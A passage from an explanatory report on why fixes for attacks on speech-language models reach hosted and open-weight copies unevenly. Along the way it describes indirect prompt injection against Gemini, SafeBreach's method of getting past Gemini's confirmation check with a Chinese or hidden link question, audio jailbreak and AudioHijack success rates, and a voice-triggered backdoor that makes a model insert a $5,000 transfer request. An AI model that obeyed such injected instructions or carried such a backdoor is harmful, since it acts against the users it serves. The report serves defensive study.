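The fullest public account of this work is *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which describes how Google DeepMind attacked successive versions of its closed Gemini models and retrained them. The paper studies the written counterpart of auditory prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model later fetches. The procedure should carry over to audio more easily than the numerical results.

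### Noticing the attack

Some attacks show up in text logs. If a model emails a user's calendar to an address she never mentioned, the host can find the tool call in the logs without listening to any audio.

A host can also see the repeated requests of attackers who work by trial and error. The black-box form of AdvWave needs only a few rounds, each visible to the host, but hidden instructions take far more attempts. Shi and colleagues used TAP, an automated method that searches for natural-sounding wordings, and needed 2,700 queries to find one that made an undefended Gemini 2.0 leak a passport number by email. They put the cost of a highly successful attack at under $10, which an attacker can afford, but thousands of similar requests are conspicuous if the host is checking for them. An attacker who has the weights makes these attempts on his own computer, and the host sees only the finished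 recording. A company that hosts a model with published weights therefore loses much of this early warning.

A finished injection is also hard to spot because it arrives from the victim's account, in what looks like an ordinary request to summarise a podcast. However, the host may receive the same podcast from many customers and can compare what the model did each time, whereas someone running a single local copy sees only their own requests.

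A hosted service can learn from outside reports about some attacks it has missed. According to daily.dev's summary of a post by Google's GenAI Security Team, Google pays for reports of vulnerabilities, follows public information about new attacks, has people and programs attack its own products, and keeps a catalogue of what they find. Chen and colleagues reported AudioHijack to Mistral and Microsoft, with sample attacks.

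### Reproducing it, and the price of stored audio

To find out what went wrong, an engineer has to run the same input through the same version of the model. The model's answers are partly random, so one harmless reply proves little. An attack that works 60% of the time would fail five times in a row in about 1% of cases, because $0.4^5 \approx 0.01$.

An engineer investigating a text attack can paste in the suspicious email, but for an audio attack she needs the waveform, because a transcript contains none of the alteration and a compressed copy may have lost it. A researcher who reports an attack can attach the file. If a customer complains that her assistant did something odd last month, the host can investigate properly only if it kept the recording. Since the host can't know in advance which recordings it will need, it would have to keep every customer's.

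That is a considerable intrusion. A recording contains the speaker's voice, which can identify her and which she can't change, and often the voices of other people who never consented. On the clinic's telephone line from the earlier example, it would also contain medical details. The host can delete recordings after a few weeks, but then it will have nothing to examine if a complaint arrives later. If it keeps only the requests that a filter flagged, it will have no record of the attacks the filter missed.

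The other steps need less stored audio. A filter can check audio as it arrives and then discard it. Retraining and testing require many examples, but the host can make them. Shi and colleagues trained Gemini on simulated conversations with fictional personal data, and a speech provider could compute adversarial audio against its own model as an attacker would. A provider that wants to store little audio could rely on outside reports and its own attacks, but it would understand fewer of the incidents that those sources miss.

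### Blocking it

A filter is usually the fastest remedy because the host can change it without retraining the model. It can also protect customers who have set their applications to keep using an old version of the model.

The filter can examine the model's input, its output, or both. The user instruction classifier, which Shi and colleagues tested, seems well suited to sound. A separate model is given the user's request and Gemini's action, but not the document Gemini read, and judges whether the action makes sense. If the user asked for a podcast summary, for example, emailing a stranger would not. Such a filter wouldn't have to detect anything in the altered audio, but it needs the user's request, which in a voice service may be part of the same audio. The evidence for sound is also discouraging so far. When Chen and colleagues had a speech-language model check its own replies against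 the user's instruction, it caught 28% of injections and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless replies.

False alarms matter a great deal at the scale of a hosted service. Shi and colleagues set another filter so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs, and considered even that rate high. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, ten of which are attacks, and its filter catches nine of them. At a 1% false-alarm rate it also flags about 10,000 harmless requests, so the share of flagged requests that are attacks is

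$\frac{9}{9 + 10{,}000} \approx 0.09\%$

If the service refused all of these requests, it would annoy 10,000 customers a day to stop nine attacks. It could instead ask the user to confirm suspicious actions, as Voxtral-Mini often did unprompted before sending an email. Fixed rules don't require the service to recognise an attack. The summary by daily.dev mentions rules that clean up web addresses and limit which tools can be used after one another. A rule against sending email straight after processing a stranger's recording would work even if nobody could hear the attack, but it would also block some legitimate requests.

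Suspending accounts helps mostly against jailbreaks. The host can cut off a customer who keeps trying to extract forbidden answers, forcing them to open another account. In an injection, the account belongs to the victim, so suspending it would punish the victim, while the attacker may not have an account.

### Retraining and testing

A filter does not stop the model itself from confusing material it should analyse with instructions it should follow. Shi and colleagues tried to reduce this confusion in Gemini 2.5. They created varied conversations in which the model used tools and had access to invented secrets, then ran automated attacks to generate thousands of hidden instructions that worked. To get examples of correct behaviour, they had the model respond to each attack again with a warning in its prompt, and kept the answers that ignored the attacker and did what the user had asked.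 They fine-tuned the model on these answers and trained it further with reinforcement learning. The training included attacks through the email tool, but they reserved the calendar tool for testing.

The table shows how often three automated attacks then obtained a passport number. Actor Critic and TAP search for natural language, while Beam Search looks for effective strings of random tokens.

| Attack and tool | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
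|---|---|---|
| TAP, email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| TAP, calendar | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic, email | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Actor Critic, calendar | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search, email | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Beam Search, calendar | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell from 89% to 42%. The two models also differ in other ways, so this training may not explain the whole drop. But Shi and colleagues had tested Gemini since early 2024 and found that greater general ability didn't make it more resistant, and occasionally made it easier to attack, which suggests that the training caused most of the improvement. The average understates the risk, because an attacker can choose the method that works best. With the calendar tool, that was TAP, which still succeeded nearly every time.

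Before running new attacks on Gemini 2.5, Shi and colleagues replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks made for Gemini 2.0. The success rate dropped from 92% to 18%, but they write that they would have overestimated the new model's resistance if they had stopped there. A speech provider would make the same mistake if it tested a fix only by replaying the recording that prompted it. It has to compute new recordings against the new model, which takes an attacker an hour or two.

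The best result came from combining a warning with retraining. The warning, placed after the untrusted text, told the model not to reveal private information. With it, TAP's success rate with the calendar tool was 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on the retrained Gemini 2.5. The warning may get in the way when a user does want to share private data, and the experiments covered only attacks that aim at a single additional tool call. But the tests left out the safeguards that surround Gemini in Google's products, so real attackers face more obstacles than these figures reflect. Google (2025) also describes training as one part of a layered defence in those products.

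The host also has to check that the new model still does its ordinary work well. The retrained Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other leading models on a public leaderboard based on users' preferences, so any loss in quality was not obvious. A speech model trained to treat strange sounds as possible attacks might also work less well for people with unusual voices or poor telephone lines, and this could easily go unnoticed in an overall score.

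### Replacing the model for everyone

Once the new model passes, the provider can make it the default, as xAI did with Grok Voice 3.0. Applications set to use an older version keep using it until the provider retires it.

Withdrawing an old model can take months. In *Deprecations*, its withdrawal schedule, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for most generally available models and three for specialised variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. In September 2025 it told developers that it would remove the preview versions of GPT-4o Realtime, a closed speech-language model, in six months. It shut them down on 7 May 2026, nearly eight months after the announcement. A customer who stays on an old version during the notice period may miss improvements made in the new one, though the host can still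 change the filters around both.

A hosted service can also retire versions that customers have adapted. OpenAI withdraws fine-tuned models on the same schedule as the models they derive from. The provider of an open-weight model has no such control over derivatives. Some developers may be able to reserve dedicated capacity and keep using an OpenAI model after its shutdown date, but OpenAI would know who they are.

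### The Gemini notification attack

*Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), by the security company SafeBreach, describes a case that shows most of this process with dates. The company's researchers hijacked Gemini's voice assistant on Android phones using the text of notifications rather than altered sound. An attacker sent the user a message through WhatsApp, Slack, SMS or a similar service. When the user asked Gemini to read out her notifications, Gemini took in the attacker's instructions with them.

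Google had already strengthened Gemini after an earlier SafeBreach attack that used calendar invitations. In that attack, a hidden instruction told Gemini to wait until the user said something harmless like "thanks" and then open the user's windows through a connected home system. When SafeBreach tried this again, Gemini refused every time. But the researchers found that Gemini would open the windows if it had first asked "Do you want to open the window?" and the user had said yes. They concluded that a security check was comparing the user's last words with Gemini's last output.

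So they arranged for the check to process one question and the user to answer another. In one version, Gemini's reply contained a question about the window in Chinese, followed by a question in English about whether that was all the user needed. A user who knew no Chinese would take the first question for a glitch and say yes to the second. In another version, the question about the window was in the text of a link, which Gemini displayed but did not read aloud. A driver would hear only "are you there?" and say yes. The researchers used these tricks to open windows, make a phone join a Zoom call and stream video, and plant a false name in Gemini's long-term memory.

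The weakness lay partly in the voice interface. Gemini turns on the microphone after it asks a question, which encourages quick answers, and people often use Gemini when they can't look at the screen. Spoken confirmation protects the user only if she heard the question.

SafeBreach reported the attack on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had mitigated it. SecurityWeek gives the same timeline. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* adds that Google made the change on its servers and that the researchers found no evidence of real attacks. SafeBreach published the details in June 2026, more than six months after the fix. Publication was fairly safe by then because no user could still be running a copy of the old classifier.

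Google's response took 89 days, although SafeBreach says the company gave it high priority. A central update reaches everyone quickly, but the provider has to develop it first, and all users are exposed until then. Google says the fix worked, but the attack had already got past an earlier round of fixes, so another variant may get past this one.

The update route would work just as well for adversarial audio, but the classifier might not. SafeBreach's instructions were words, which a text classifier can process even in Chinese. In an AudioHijack recording, a classifier would have to detect either a faint, calculated echo or the attack's effects. A new classifier would not remove false memories or scheduled tasks that an attacker had already planted, but the host stores these and can search for them.

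### AudioHijack on hosted models

Hosting did not stop AudioHijack. Chen and colleagues sent recordings computed on local models to three hosted ones, Phi-4-Multimodal on Microsoft's Azure and the current versions of Voxtral-Mini and Voxtral-Small at Mistral. They used a local Voxtral-Mini to compute the recordings for both Voxtral services. Voxtral-Small has the same kind of audio encoder but a different language model, with 24 billion parameters instead of 3 billion.

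| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini | Voxtral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims it can't hear the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses a harmless request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States fabricated facts | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Delivers a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Changes persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

These rates somewhat overstate the attack's success, because Chen and colleagues used only attempts that had already succeeded locally, 50 for each kind of misbehaviour. On the local models, tool misuse worked about 85% of the time. If the attempts that failed there would also have failed on the hosted service, the overall rate for tool misuse would be around 50% on Phi-4-Multimodal and 56% on Voxtral-Mini. With 50 attempts, each figure in the table could also be off by ten points or more by chance. Even at the lower rates, the attack works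 about half the time against a commercial service, without the attacker knowing exactly how the service presents its tools to the model.

Whatever safeguards the two companies had in place failed to stop most of the attacks on the models the recordings were made for. A host can respond to an attack, but it may not be protected against one it hasn't seen before.

The last column suggests how much replacing a model can help. The same recordings worked 72% of the time on average against Voxtral-Mini and 45% against Voxtral-Small. A provider that moved its customers from Mini to Small would have weakened the existing recordings for all of them at once, and the phishing link would rarely have worked. The protection might be brief, because the attacker can compute new recordings if the provider also publishes the new model's weights.

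None of this is good evidence about closed models, because in every case the attacker had the weights of the hosted model or a closely related one. Chen and colleagues consider transfer between model families insufficient. In the AudioJailbreak tests, transferred recordings never got the closed GPT-4o-Audio to answer a harmful request.

### Jailbreaks that work on closed models

Keeping the weights secret doesn't prevent jailbreaks in plain speech. In their first experiment in *Now You Hear Me*, Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026) varied only how a synthetic voice delivered a prompt, without editing the words or individual audio samples. They used DeepInception, a text jailbreak that wraps a forbidden request in nested stories, and had a speech synthesiser read it in five styles, including a firm command, an urgent order and a warm, confiding tone. They tested GPT-4o Realtime and Gemini 2.0 Flash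 on three standard sets of harmful requests and used GPT-4o to judge whether the answers were harmful.

On GPT-4o Realtime, the typed version of the attack succeeded 40–44% of the time and the best spoken style 55–67%. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, the typed version succeeded 73–86% of the time, and speech raised this to 86–89%. Yu and colleagues compare the best of five spoken styles with a single typed version, which favours speech a little. A persuasive voice doesn't help against every model. On the open-weight Qwen2.5-Omni, the spoken version did worse than the typed one.

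The second experiment used the black-box form of AdvWave, which rewrites a request after each refusal, for 30 rounds.

| Closed model | Ordinary synthetic voice | With the most effective style in each round |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 84–89% | 91–96% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87–90% | 93–98% |

Style added between 4 and 9 percentage points, so most of the attack's success came from repeated attempts, as with the 40 persuasive versions that Peng and colleagues tried. A host is well placed to notice this kind of attack, since all 30 rounds reach its servers. Counting only harmful answers can't show what would happen if the host suspended the account after the tenth round.

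OpenAI shut down the last GPT-4o Realtime previews on its list and the main GPT-4o-Audio preview in May 2026, and Google Cloud scheduled Gemini 2.0 Flash for retirement on 1 June. In November 2026, however, OpenAI still listed a model called "gpt-4o-realtime", without "preview" in its name, as available until January 2027. The entry may be a mistake. In the forum thread *The model gpt-4o-audio does not exist or you do not have access*, a developer, priyata.kaneria, reported an error when she requested the related model "gpt-4o-audio" from the same list, and another user replied that no model of that name had ever existed.

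The versions that Yu and colleagues attacked are therefore probably no longer in general use. OpenAI recommends gpt-realtime-2.1 as the replacement, but only a new test could show whether it resists these jailbreaks better. Outsiders can no longer run the old and new versions side by side, so they depend largely on the provider for evidence of progress. When a model's weights are published, anyone can repeat the original experiment.

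## Why do fixes not reach running copies?

To correct an open-weight model, the provider publishes new weights, but somebody has to install them on each machine that holds the old ones. The people who could do so often haven't heard of the fix, because nobody knows where all the copies are.

### From the repository to the device

Several parties may handle a weight file before it runs on a device. The table shows who is likely to know about the copy at each step, who could replace it, and what usually makes replacing it difficult.

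| Where the copy is | Who knows about it | Who could replace it | Usual obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's repository | Everyone | The provider | Few, while the provider maintains the model |
| Mirror on another site | The mirror's maintainer | The maintainer | No automatic link to the original |
| Compressed version | Its maker, and the public if it is online | Its maker | Converting and testing again |
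| Fine-tuned version | Its maker, and the public if it is online | Its maker | Repeating the training, perhaps without the data |
| Application | The developer | The developer | A pinned version, the cost of retesting |
| Device | The owner, sometimes the developer | The owner, or the developer through an update | No connection, no notice, no one maintaining it |

A provider can publish a correction in the model's old repository or in a new one, and the choice affects which applications receive it. Hugging Face's usual loading function, from_pretrained(), fetches the latest revision from whichever repository the program names. An application that starts up with an internet connection would therefore receive a correction published in the old repository, unless its developer had pinned it to one revision. Pinning is sensible because it keeps results reproducible and stops anyone who takes over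 the repository from substituting a different file, but it also blocks fixes.

If a developer publishes the correction in a repository with a new name, even an unpinned application keeps loading the old model. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) examined 330 major versions of language models and found that 57% were released in separate repositories. Xinference, which people use to run models on their own servers, ties its built-in Qwen2-Audio to one named repository, according to its *qwen2-audio-instruct* page. A user who selects that model therefore gets Qwen2-Audio even if Alibaba has published successors.

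Providers sometimes correct a model in place. Protect AI's *openai / whisper-large-v2* lists changes to OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, including fixes for a missing tokenizer entry and wrong settings for long recordings. Anyone who downloaded the model before those fixes and never updated their copy still has the errors. By contrast, Qwen, the Alibaba team behind Qwen2-Audio, had recorded only seven changes to the chat version's repository by April 2025, nine months after opening it, and the latest was to the description.

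A mirror is an exact copy of a model on another site. For example, *Whisper*, a page on the Chinese hosting site GitCode, offers a mirror of Whisper large-v2. OpenAI cannot change the files there, so the mirror's users get a correction only if its maintainer copies it over.

Compression adds to the work of distributing a fix. At 16 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 GB, which is too much for many laptops, so third parties make smaller versions. Vokra, for example, converted Qwen2-Audio to GGUF, a file format popular for running models on ordinary computers. If Alibaba corrected the original, Vokra would have to download it, convert it again, check the result and publish it. Each user would then have to download the new file. Vokra's page showed only 14 downloads in the preceding month, which gives it little reason to update its version.

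Makers often produce several compressed versions of one model, and each must be rebuilt separately. According to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), 99.41% of compressed models on Hugging Face have no further derivatives, so repairing one almost never repairs another. Some conversions also depend on a particular operating system. *VibeVoice CoreAI* packages a Microsoft speech recogniser for a test version of macOS 27. Its maker warns that the files may need to be exported again for the final release, so they may need maintenance even if Microsoft never changes the model.

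Fine-tuned versions are even harder to rebuild. Someone who adapted a model to medical telephone calls would have to repeat the training on the corrected weights, but may have already deleted the recordings to protect patients. Models that reuse another model's parts have a similar problem. MayaKD's *Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B* attaches a frozen Whisper encoder to another model. If OpenAI changed that encoder, MayaKD couldn't simply swap in the new one, because the rest of the model was trained to use the old one's output.

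An application may hide from its users which speech model it runs and where that model came from. AEmotion Studio, a private company, mirrors Microsoft's speech models in its *VibeVoice* repository, and its program MAESTRO downloads the models it needs from there. The company can change the mirror, but a user who has never heard of VibeVoice would not connect a warning about it with MAESTRO.

Replacing the file on the last machine in the chain may take a minute or be practically impossible. UMass Unity's *Openai-whisper* page describes a shared copy that the administrators of a university computing cluster downloaded on 13 March 2025. They could replace it at once, though researchers in the middle of a study might object because they need comparable results. A Raspberry Pi in a workshop without a network gets a new model only when somebody brings one over. In both places the old file keeps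 working, because it doesn't expire and the provider can't revoke it.

### Counting the copies

A provider that wants to warn its users must know who they are, but it usually has only a download count. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed the complete download history of Hugging Face from June 2020 to August 2025. They found that raw counts greatly overstate the use of old models, because automated software keeps fetching them without doing anything useful with them. For example, the program vLLM downloads a small model called OPT-125M whenever its developers' automatic tests run.

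Counts can also be too low. Many researchers may share one copy on a university cluster, and outsiders don't see how often people copy a file from one disk to another.

Some repositories require users to accept conditions and share their contact information before downloading, which would give the provider a mailing list. But these repositories accounted for only 1.2% of 2025 downloads in the sample of heavily downloaded models that Longpre and colleagues studied. The list would also miss everyone who got the model from a mirror or as part of an application. An application could report which model it is running, but many people choose a local model so that no data is sent back.

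Derivatives are also hard to count. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reconstructed family trees among the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face, some with many generations. These trees depend on how uploaders label their work. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found no single marker for compressed models on the site, so it identified them by searching names and tags for terms such as "gguf" and "4bit". Intel's *whisper-large-v2-int4-ov* is a 4-bit compression of Whisper large-v2, but the site's family tree lists it in a group of 293 models labelled "Finetuned". A provider could use these trees to contact many of the people who publish derivatives, but not those who keep theirs private.

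People still download superseded speech models. OpenAI replaced Whisper large-v2 with large-v3 in November 2023, but in June 2026 Endor Labs' *openai/whisper-large-v2* page still listed 99,190 downloads of large-v2, without stating the period. A user's list called *Moje* showed 4.89 million downloads of large-v3, so most people downloading Whisper had probably moved on. Qwen's page for Qwen-Audio, an older speech-language model from 2023, showed 1,712 downloads in a month in May 2026. These figures don't measure how many copies are in use, but they mean that a provider trying to remove a flaw has to deal with new vulnerable copies as well as existing ones.

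Three organisations that repackage models for easier use accounted for over 22% of recent downloads in data from Longpre and colleagues. The original providers don't control those repositories, but a provider with an urgent fix could reach many users by persuading a few repackagers to rebuild their versions quickly. Users would still have to download the new versions.

### How often developers replace a model

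The best measurement comes from open-source software. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) compared successive releases of 310 GitHub projects that use published models, looking for changes in the models and in the ordinary software libraries the projects also rely on.

| | Models | Libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of successive releases with any change | 14.4% | 38.1% |
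| Release lines that ever removed one | 8.2% | 35.5% |
| Release lines that ever replaced one with another | 5.1% | 7.3% |
| Additions as a share of all changes | 88.6% | 37.6% |

From one version of a project to the next, developers mostly add models and leave the old ones in place. Of 1,426 model changes, only 44 replaced one model with another.

The comparison with libraries exaggerates the difference somewhat. Version updates make up 39% of the library changes, and the study has no such category for models. A project that always loads the latest revision can receive new weights without a code change. Most of these projects had no security reason to switch, so the low rates don't show how developers would respond to an urgent warning. The study also doesn't cover phones or household devices, where updating is probably harder.

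Users may struggle to find out whether a project has changed its model. Banyongrakkul and colleagues found documentation for 38% of model changes, compared with 67% of a sample of library changes. They also found developers who were unsure how well a model worked and added a second one to test it.

Operators have good reason to be cautious about updating a speech model. When developers change a software library, they can list what they altered and run tests with definite right answers. Retraining a speech model may affect its response to any recording, so developers can't list everything that changed. A clinic with a telephone agent would have to check again that the model understands elderly callers and the names of drugs, and that it still writes tool calls in the form its booking system expects. The provider's tests don't cover the clinic's fine-tuned version. If the old model has caused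 no visible trouble, the clinic may well decide that updating it is riskier than keeping it.

### A worked example

Suppose that a provider publishes a fix that works perfectly, that operators never update 30% of the copies, and that they replace the rest gradually. On any day, they update about one in 90 of the copies in this second group that are still waiting. All these figures are invented. The share of copies still vulnerable after $t$ days is then

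$V(t) = 0.3 + 0.7e^{-t/90}$

The 90 days are a time constant, so about 37% of the second group still lacks the update after that period. The table also shows what happens if willing operators update twice as fast, or if the share of copies that never get an update falls by half.

| Days after the fix | 30% never updated, 90-day time constant | 30% never updated, 45-day time constant | 15% never updated, 90-day time constant |
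|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 80% | 66% | 76% |
| 90 | 56% | 39% | 46% |
| 180 | 39% | 31% | 27% |
| 365 | 31% | 30% | 16% |
| Average days of exposure per copy in the first year | 171 | 141 | 130 |

The last row comes from adding up the vulnerable share over the year:

$\int_0^{365} V(t)\,dt = 0.3 \times 365 + 0.7 \times 90 \times (1 - e^{-365/90}) \approx 171$

If a company replaces a hosted model for all its customers on the day the fix is ready, the corresponding figure is zero, except for customers who stay on an old version. Neither figure includes the time the provider needs to develop the fix.

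Faster updates help most in the first few months but barely change the share of copies that are patched after a year. Reminding people who would have updated anyway therefore helps against an attack that is already spreading, but lasting protection requires getting fixes to the copies that nobody maintains.

The formula is optimistic about the chain. It assumes that everyone can start updating on the first day. If a repackager and an application developer together need 60 days to rebuild, the whole curve shifts by 60 days, and 80% of copies are still vulnerable on day 90. Some intermediaries never rebuild at all. If a fix has to pass through three parties and each passes it on in 80% of cases, it reaches only

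$0.8^3 \approx 51\%$

of the copies. The formula also leaves out people who install the old version after the fix. It does treat every copy as equally important, though, and that may be too pessimistic. An abandoned experiment on a laptop counts as much as a clinic's telephone agent, and the clinic is probably more likely to update.

### Do derivatives inherit the weakness?

An unpatched derivative is a problem only if attacks work on it, and they probably do work on compressed versions. Compression rounds each weight, and a good conversion changes the model's answers as little as possible. So a recording that makes the original model produce the attacker's reply with high confidence should often still work after rounding, though one that barely works on the original might not.

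Fine-tuning can change a model more, depending on which parts the developer trains. MayaKD's model has exactly the same encoder weights as the Whisper version it comes from, so it encodes sound in the same way before passing it to the language model. The processing after that may be quite different.

The attack studies described earlier did not measure whether attacks on a model also work on its derivatives. The nearest result is from AudioHijack, which had a 45% success rate on Voxtral-Small using recordings computed for Voxtral-Mini. A lightly fine-tuned or compressed copy is usually far closer to its original than Voxtral-Small is to Voxtral-Mini, so a considerable share of attacks would probably work on the copy too. This is an inference, and the rate could vary a lot between derivatives.

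An attacker can download a public fine-tuned model and compute a new adversarial recording against it. Uncertainty about whether an existing recording will work on a fine-tuned model therefore mainly protects operators who keep their fine-tuned weights private, and they can't know how much protection they have without testing.

### Microsoft's withdrawal of VibeVoice

If a provider can't update the copies, it might try to stop the model from spreading. Microsoft tried this in 2025 with VibeVoice, which turns text into long conversations between up to four synthetic voices. VibeVoice isn't a speech-language model in the sense used here, and Microsoft withdrew it because of misuse rather than adversarial audio, but weight files for both kinds of model spread in the same way.

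Microsoft released the VibeVoice code and a smaller model on 25 August 2025, and the weights of a larger model, VibeVoice-Large (also called VibeVoice-7B), a day later. By 4 September it had taken down the repository and models, and volunteers had put a backup of the code online. The repository returned the next day without the text-to-speech code. Microsoft explains in the news section of *VibeVoice* (2025) that it had discovered uses "inconsistent with the stated intent". In an earlier, more tentative version of the notice, preserved in a copy of the repository, Microsoft (2025) said it had disabled the repository "until we are confident" about its use.

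The withdrawal was partial. *VibeVoice-TTS*, a copy of Microsoft's documentation, marks the weights of the larger model as "Disabled" but still links to the smaller one. The collection page for Microsoft's *VibeVoice* showed 35,100 downloads of the smaller model in July 2026.

The larger model is easy to find elsewhere. VibeVoice came out under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute it and has no provision for recalling it. One re-upload, *VibeVoice 7B*, relies on its uploader's reading of that licence and tells any rights holder who disagrees to send Hugging Face a copyright complaint. A compressed version, *VibeVoice 7B GGUF for audio.cpp*, was online in August 2026. AEmotion Studio combined the models with the code that volunteers had saved so that MAESTRO could keep using them.

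Another re-upload, titled *VibeVoice*, is a copy of a copy. Its uploader kept Microsoft's original description, including the promise that if problems come to light, "we will update this repository with appropriate mitigations". Microsoft cannot update this repository because it belongs to someone else, but a user who reads the promise might reasonably expect a fix to arrive there.

The withdrawal probably had some effect. People who visit only the official page won't get the larger model, and the copy of a copy had three downloads in the month before someone recorded the page. Other copies may be more popular, and no total download count is available. But even if Hugging Face deleted every re-upload, the files on people's own disks would remain. When a model has a security flaw, withdrawal can also remove the page where operators would have looked for the corrected version. A provider that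 wants to discourage new downloads would do better to leave the page up with a warning and a link to the replacement.

### Copies with a flaw added on purpose

Copies of a model can also contain flaws that its provider never put there. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when a certain trigger appears in its input. Antipov (2026) covered the paper for the Russian site SecurityLab on 22 October 2026, in *Вы сказали «привет», а ИИ услышал «переведи $5000»* ("You said 'hello' and the AI heard 'transfer $5,000'"), which describes speech models that secretly alter one person's words.

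Earlier audio backdoors were generally triggered by an added sound. In *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, Xin, Lyu and Ma (2026) used everyday sounds as triggers and succeeded nearly 100% of the time after tampering with 5% of the training examples. In the new attack, the trigger is a particular person's voice. The attacker alters the model beforehand and then needs no access to the victim's recordings, because the backdoor activates whenever the victim speaks.

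Krčo and colleagues first trained a speech recogniser to tell speakers apart, which makes information about the voice more prominent inside the model. They then trained it on recordings of a chosen person with false transcripts, mixed with recordings of other people with correct transcripts. For the chosen person, they used two minutes of real speech and 18 minutes of speech from a voice-cloning program. They tested the model on real recordings from other sessions, mainly of the actress Judi Dench.

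In the simplest version, the model replaced everything she said with "I am hacked". This worked on 90.2% of her recordings with Whisper-medium and 97.0% with NVIDIA's recogniser Parakeet. Other speakers triggered it in 1.7% and 0% of cases, respectively. With four other actors as targets, Whisper-medium's success rate was between 50% and 68%.

The dangerous version left her words intact and appended a request to transfer $5,000. Whisper-medium added the request to 93.2% of her recordings. The team then gave transcripts containing it to agents in a simulated bank, and the agents made the transfer in 47.9% to 82.3% of cases, depending on the language model. Multiplying the two stages gives a rough overall rate of

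$0.932 \times 0.479 \approx 45\%$ to $0.932 \times 0.823 \approx 77\%$

The main security advantage of a cascade is that its transcript can be logged, but this helps less than usual here because the false request appears in the log as if the speaker had said it. Somebody would have to compare the log with the recording to detect it.

Speech-language models were also vulnerable. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni produced the fixed phrase for 92.4% of Dench's recordings, but also for 19.5% of other people's recordings in FLEURS, a standard test set. An operator would notice that quickly. The altered Whisper-medium never produced the phrase on FLEURS, though its word error rate rose from 6.7% to 13.2%. Comparing a suspicious copy with the official model could show that the copy was less accurate, but not why.

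After ordinary fine-tuning on clean speech, the backdoor in Whisper-medium worked at most 2.3% of the time for the two actors in this test, Dev Patel and Naomi Watts. Krčo and colleagues call such training the clearest defence, but in their own results it was much less effective on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni. Fine-tuning on clean recordings of European Parliament speeches lowered the backdoor's success rate from 41.8% to 19.2% for Patel, and only from 50.9% to 45.7% for Watts. A developer who fine-tunes a compromised speech-language model could therefore pass the backdoor on without knowing it.

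It is less clear whether a borrowed encoder alone could do so. Krčo and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces a model's internal values while it runs and is unrelated to software patching. They tested two backdoored copies of Whisper-medium on 16 recordings that triggered the backdoor in only one of them. When they inserted the values from a single late encoder layer of the triggered copy into the other, the backdoor was triggered on 12 recordings. The encoder evidently matters, but both copies had already learned the false phrase, so the test doesn't show that a compromised encoder would corrupt a clean language model.

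All this assumes that an attacker can tamper with the training and that the victim then runs the resulting model. Krčo and colleagues made their compromised models in the laboratory, so their work doesn't show that such copies are circulating. An attacker would have opportunities to spread them, though, because many people get their models from a converter or re-uploader they know nothing about. Defences are also immature. *SpeechGuard* (2026) describes a gap in backdoor defences designed for speech recognition and notes that methods developed for images and text need further testing on audio.

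The provider can do little about such a copy. Correcting the official weights doesn't remove a backdoor from a file someone else altered, and the provider may never learn that the file exists. An operator can remove the backdoor by switching to the official version, if she knows to do so. Vokra publishes a checksum, a short code calculated from the file, with its version of Qwen2-Audio. A matching checksum shows that the download is the file Vokra published, but not that Vokra's conversion is faithful to Alibaba's model. The maker of *whisper large v2 fp16*, a 16-bit version of the old Whisper model, also supplies the conversion scripts and a numerical report, so a user can repeat the conversion from OpenAI's weights and compare the results. This works for compression, which anyone can easily repeat, but a fine-tuned model has no official counterpart to match.

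## Would a fix hold if it arrived?

If the clinic installs a fix for its telephone agent the day it hears of one, attackers may keep using recordings they made for the old model, or they may download the fixed version and compute new recordings against it. Some published defences stop nearly every old recording. Researchers have tested few of these defences against recordings computed against the fixed version, and those results are less encouraging.

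### What the operator would install

A provider can change the model itself, or leave it alone and add something around it.

| Form of fix | What it alters | What the operator installs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained weights | The model's parameters | A new model file, often many gigabytes | Training, then retesting every use |
| Adapter | Adds small trained matrices inside the layers | A file of perhaps tens of megabytes, and software that can insert it | Retesting |
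| Learned prefix | Adds trained vectors in front of every input | A file of under a megabyte | Retesting, slightly longer inputs |
| Warning in the prompt | The written instructions | A few lines of text | More refusals of harmless requests |
| Activation change | Values inside the network during each request | Modified software for running the model | Up to three times the computation |
| Audio filter | The recording, before the model receives it | A program in front of the model | Less accurate recognition |
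| Detector | Nothing, unless it raises an alarm | A second model, or code that reads the first one's internal values | False alarms, a short delay |

Most of these fixes can change the model's answer to any request, so the clinic would have to retest its agent. A detector doesn't affect answers unless it raises an alarm, which makes it easier to adopt.

### A patch of under a megabyte

Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Patching LLMs Like Software* that providers send customers small safety patches between major releases, which they say usually come once or twice a year. Their patch is a learned prefix made of vectors that have the same form as those representing words but needn't correspond to real words. The model's own weights don't change.

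The provider trains the prefix so that the old model answers more like a safer one. Ideally it would choose the prefix $P$ that minimises

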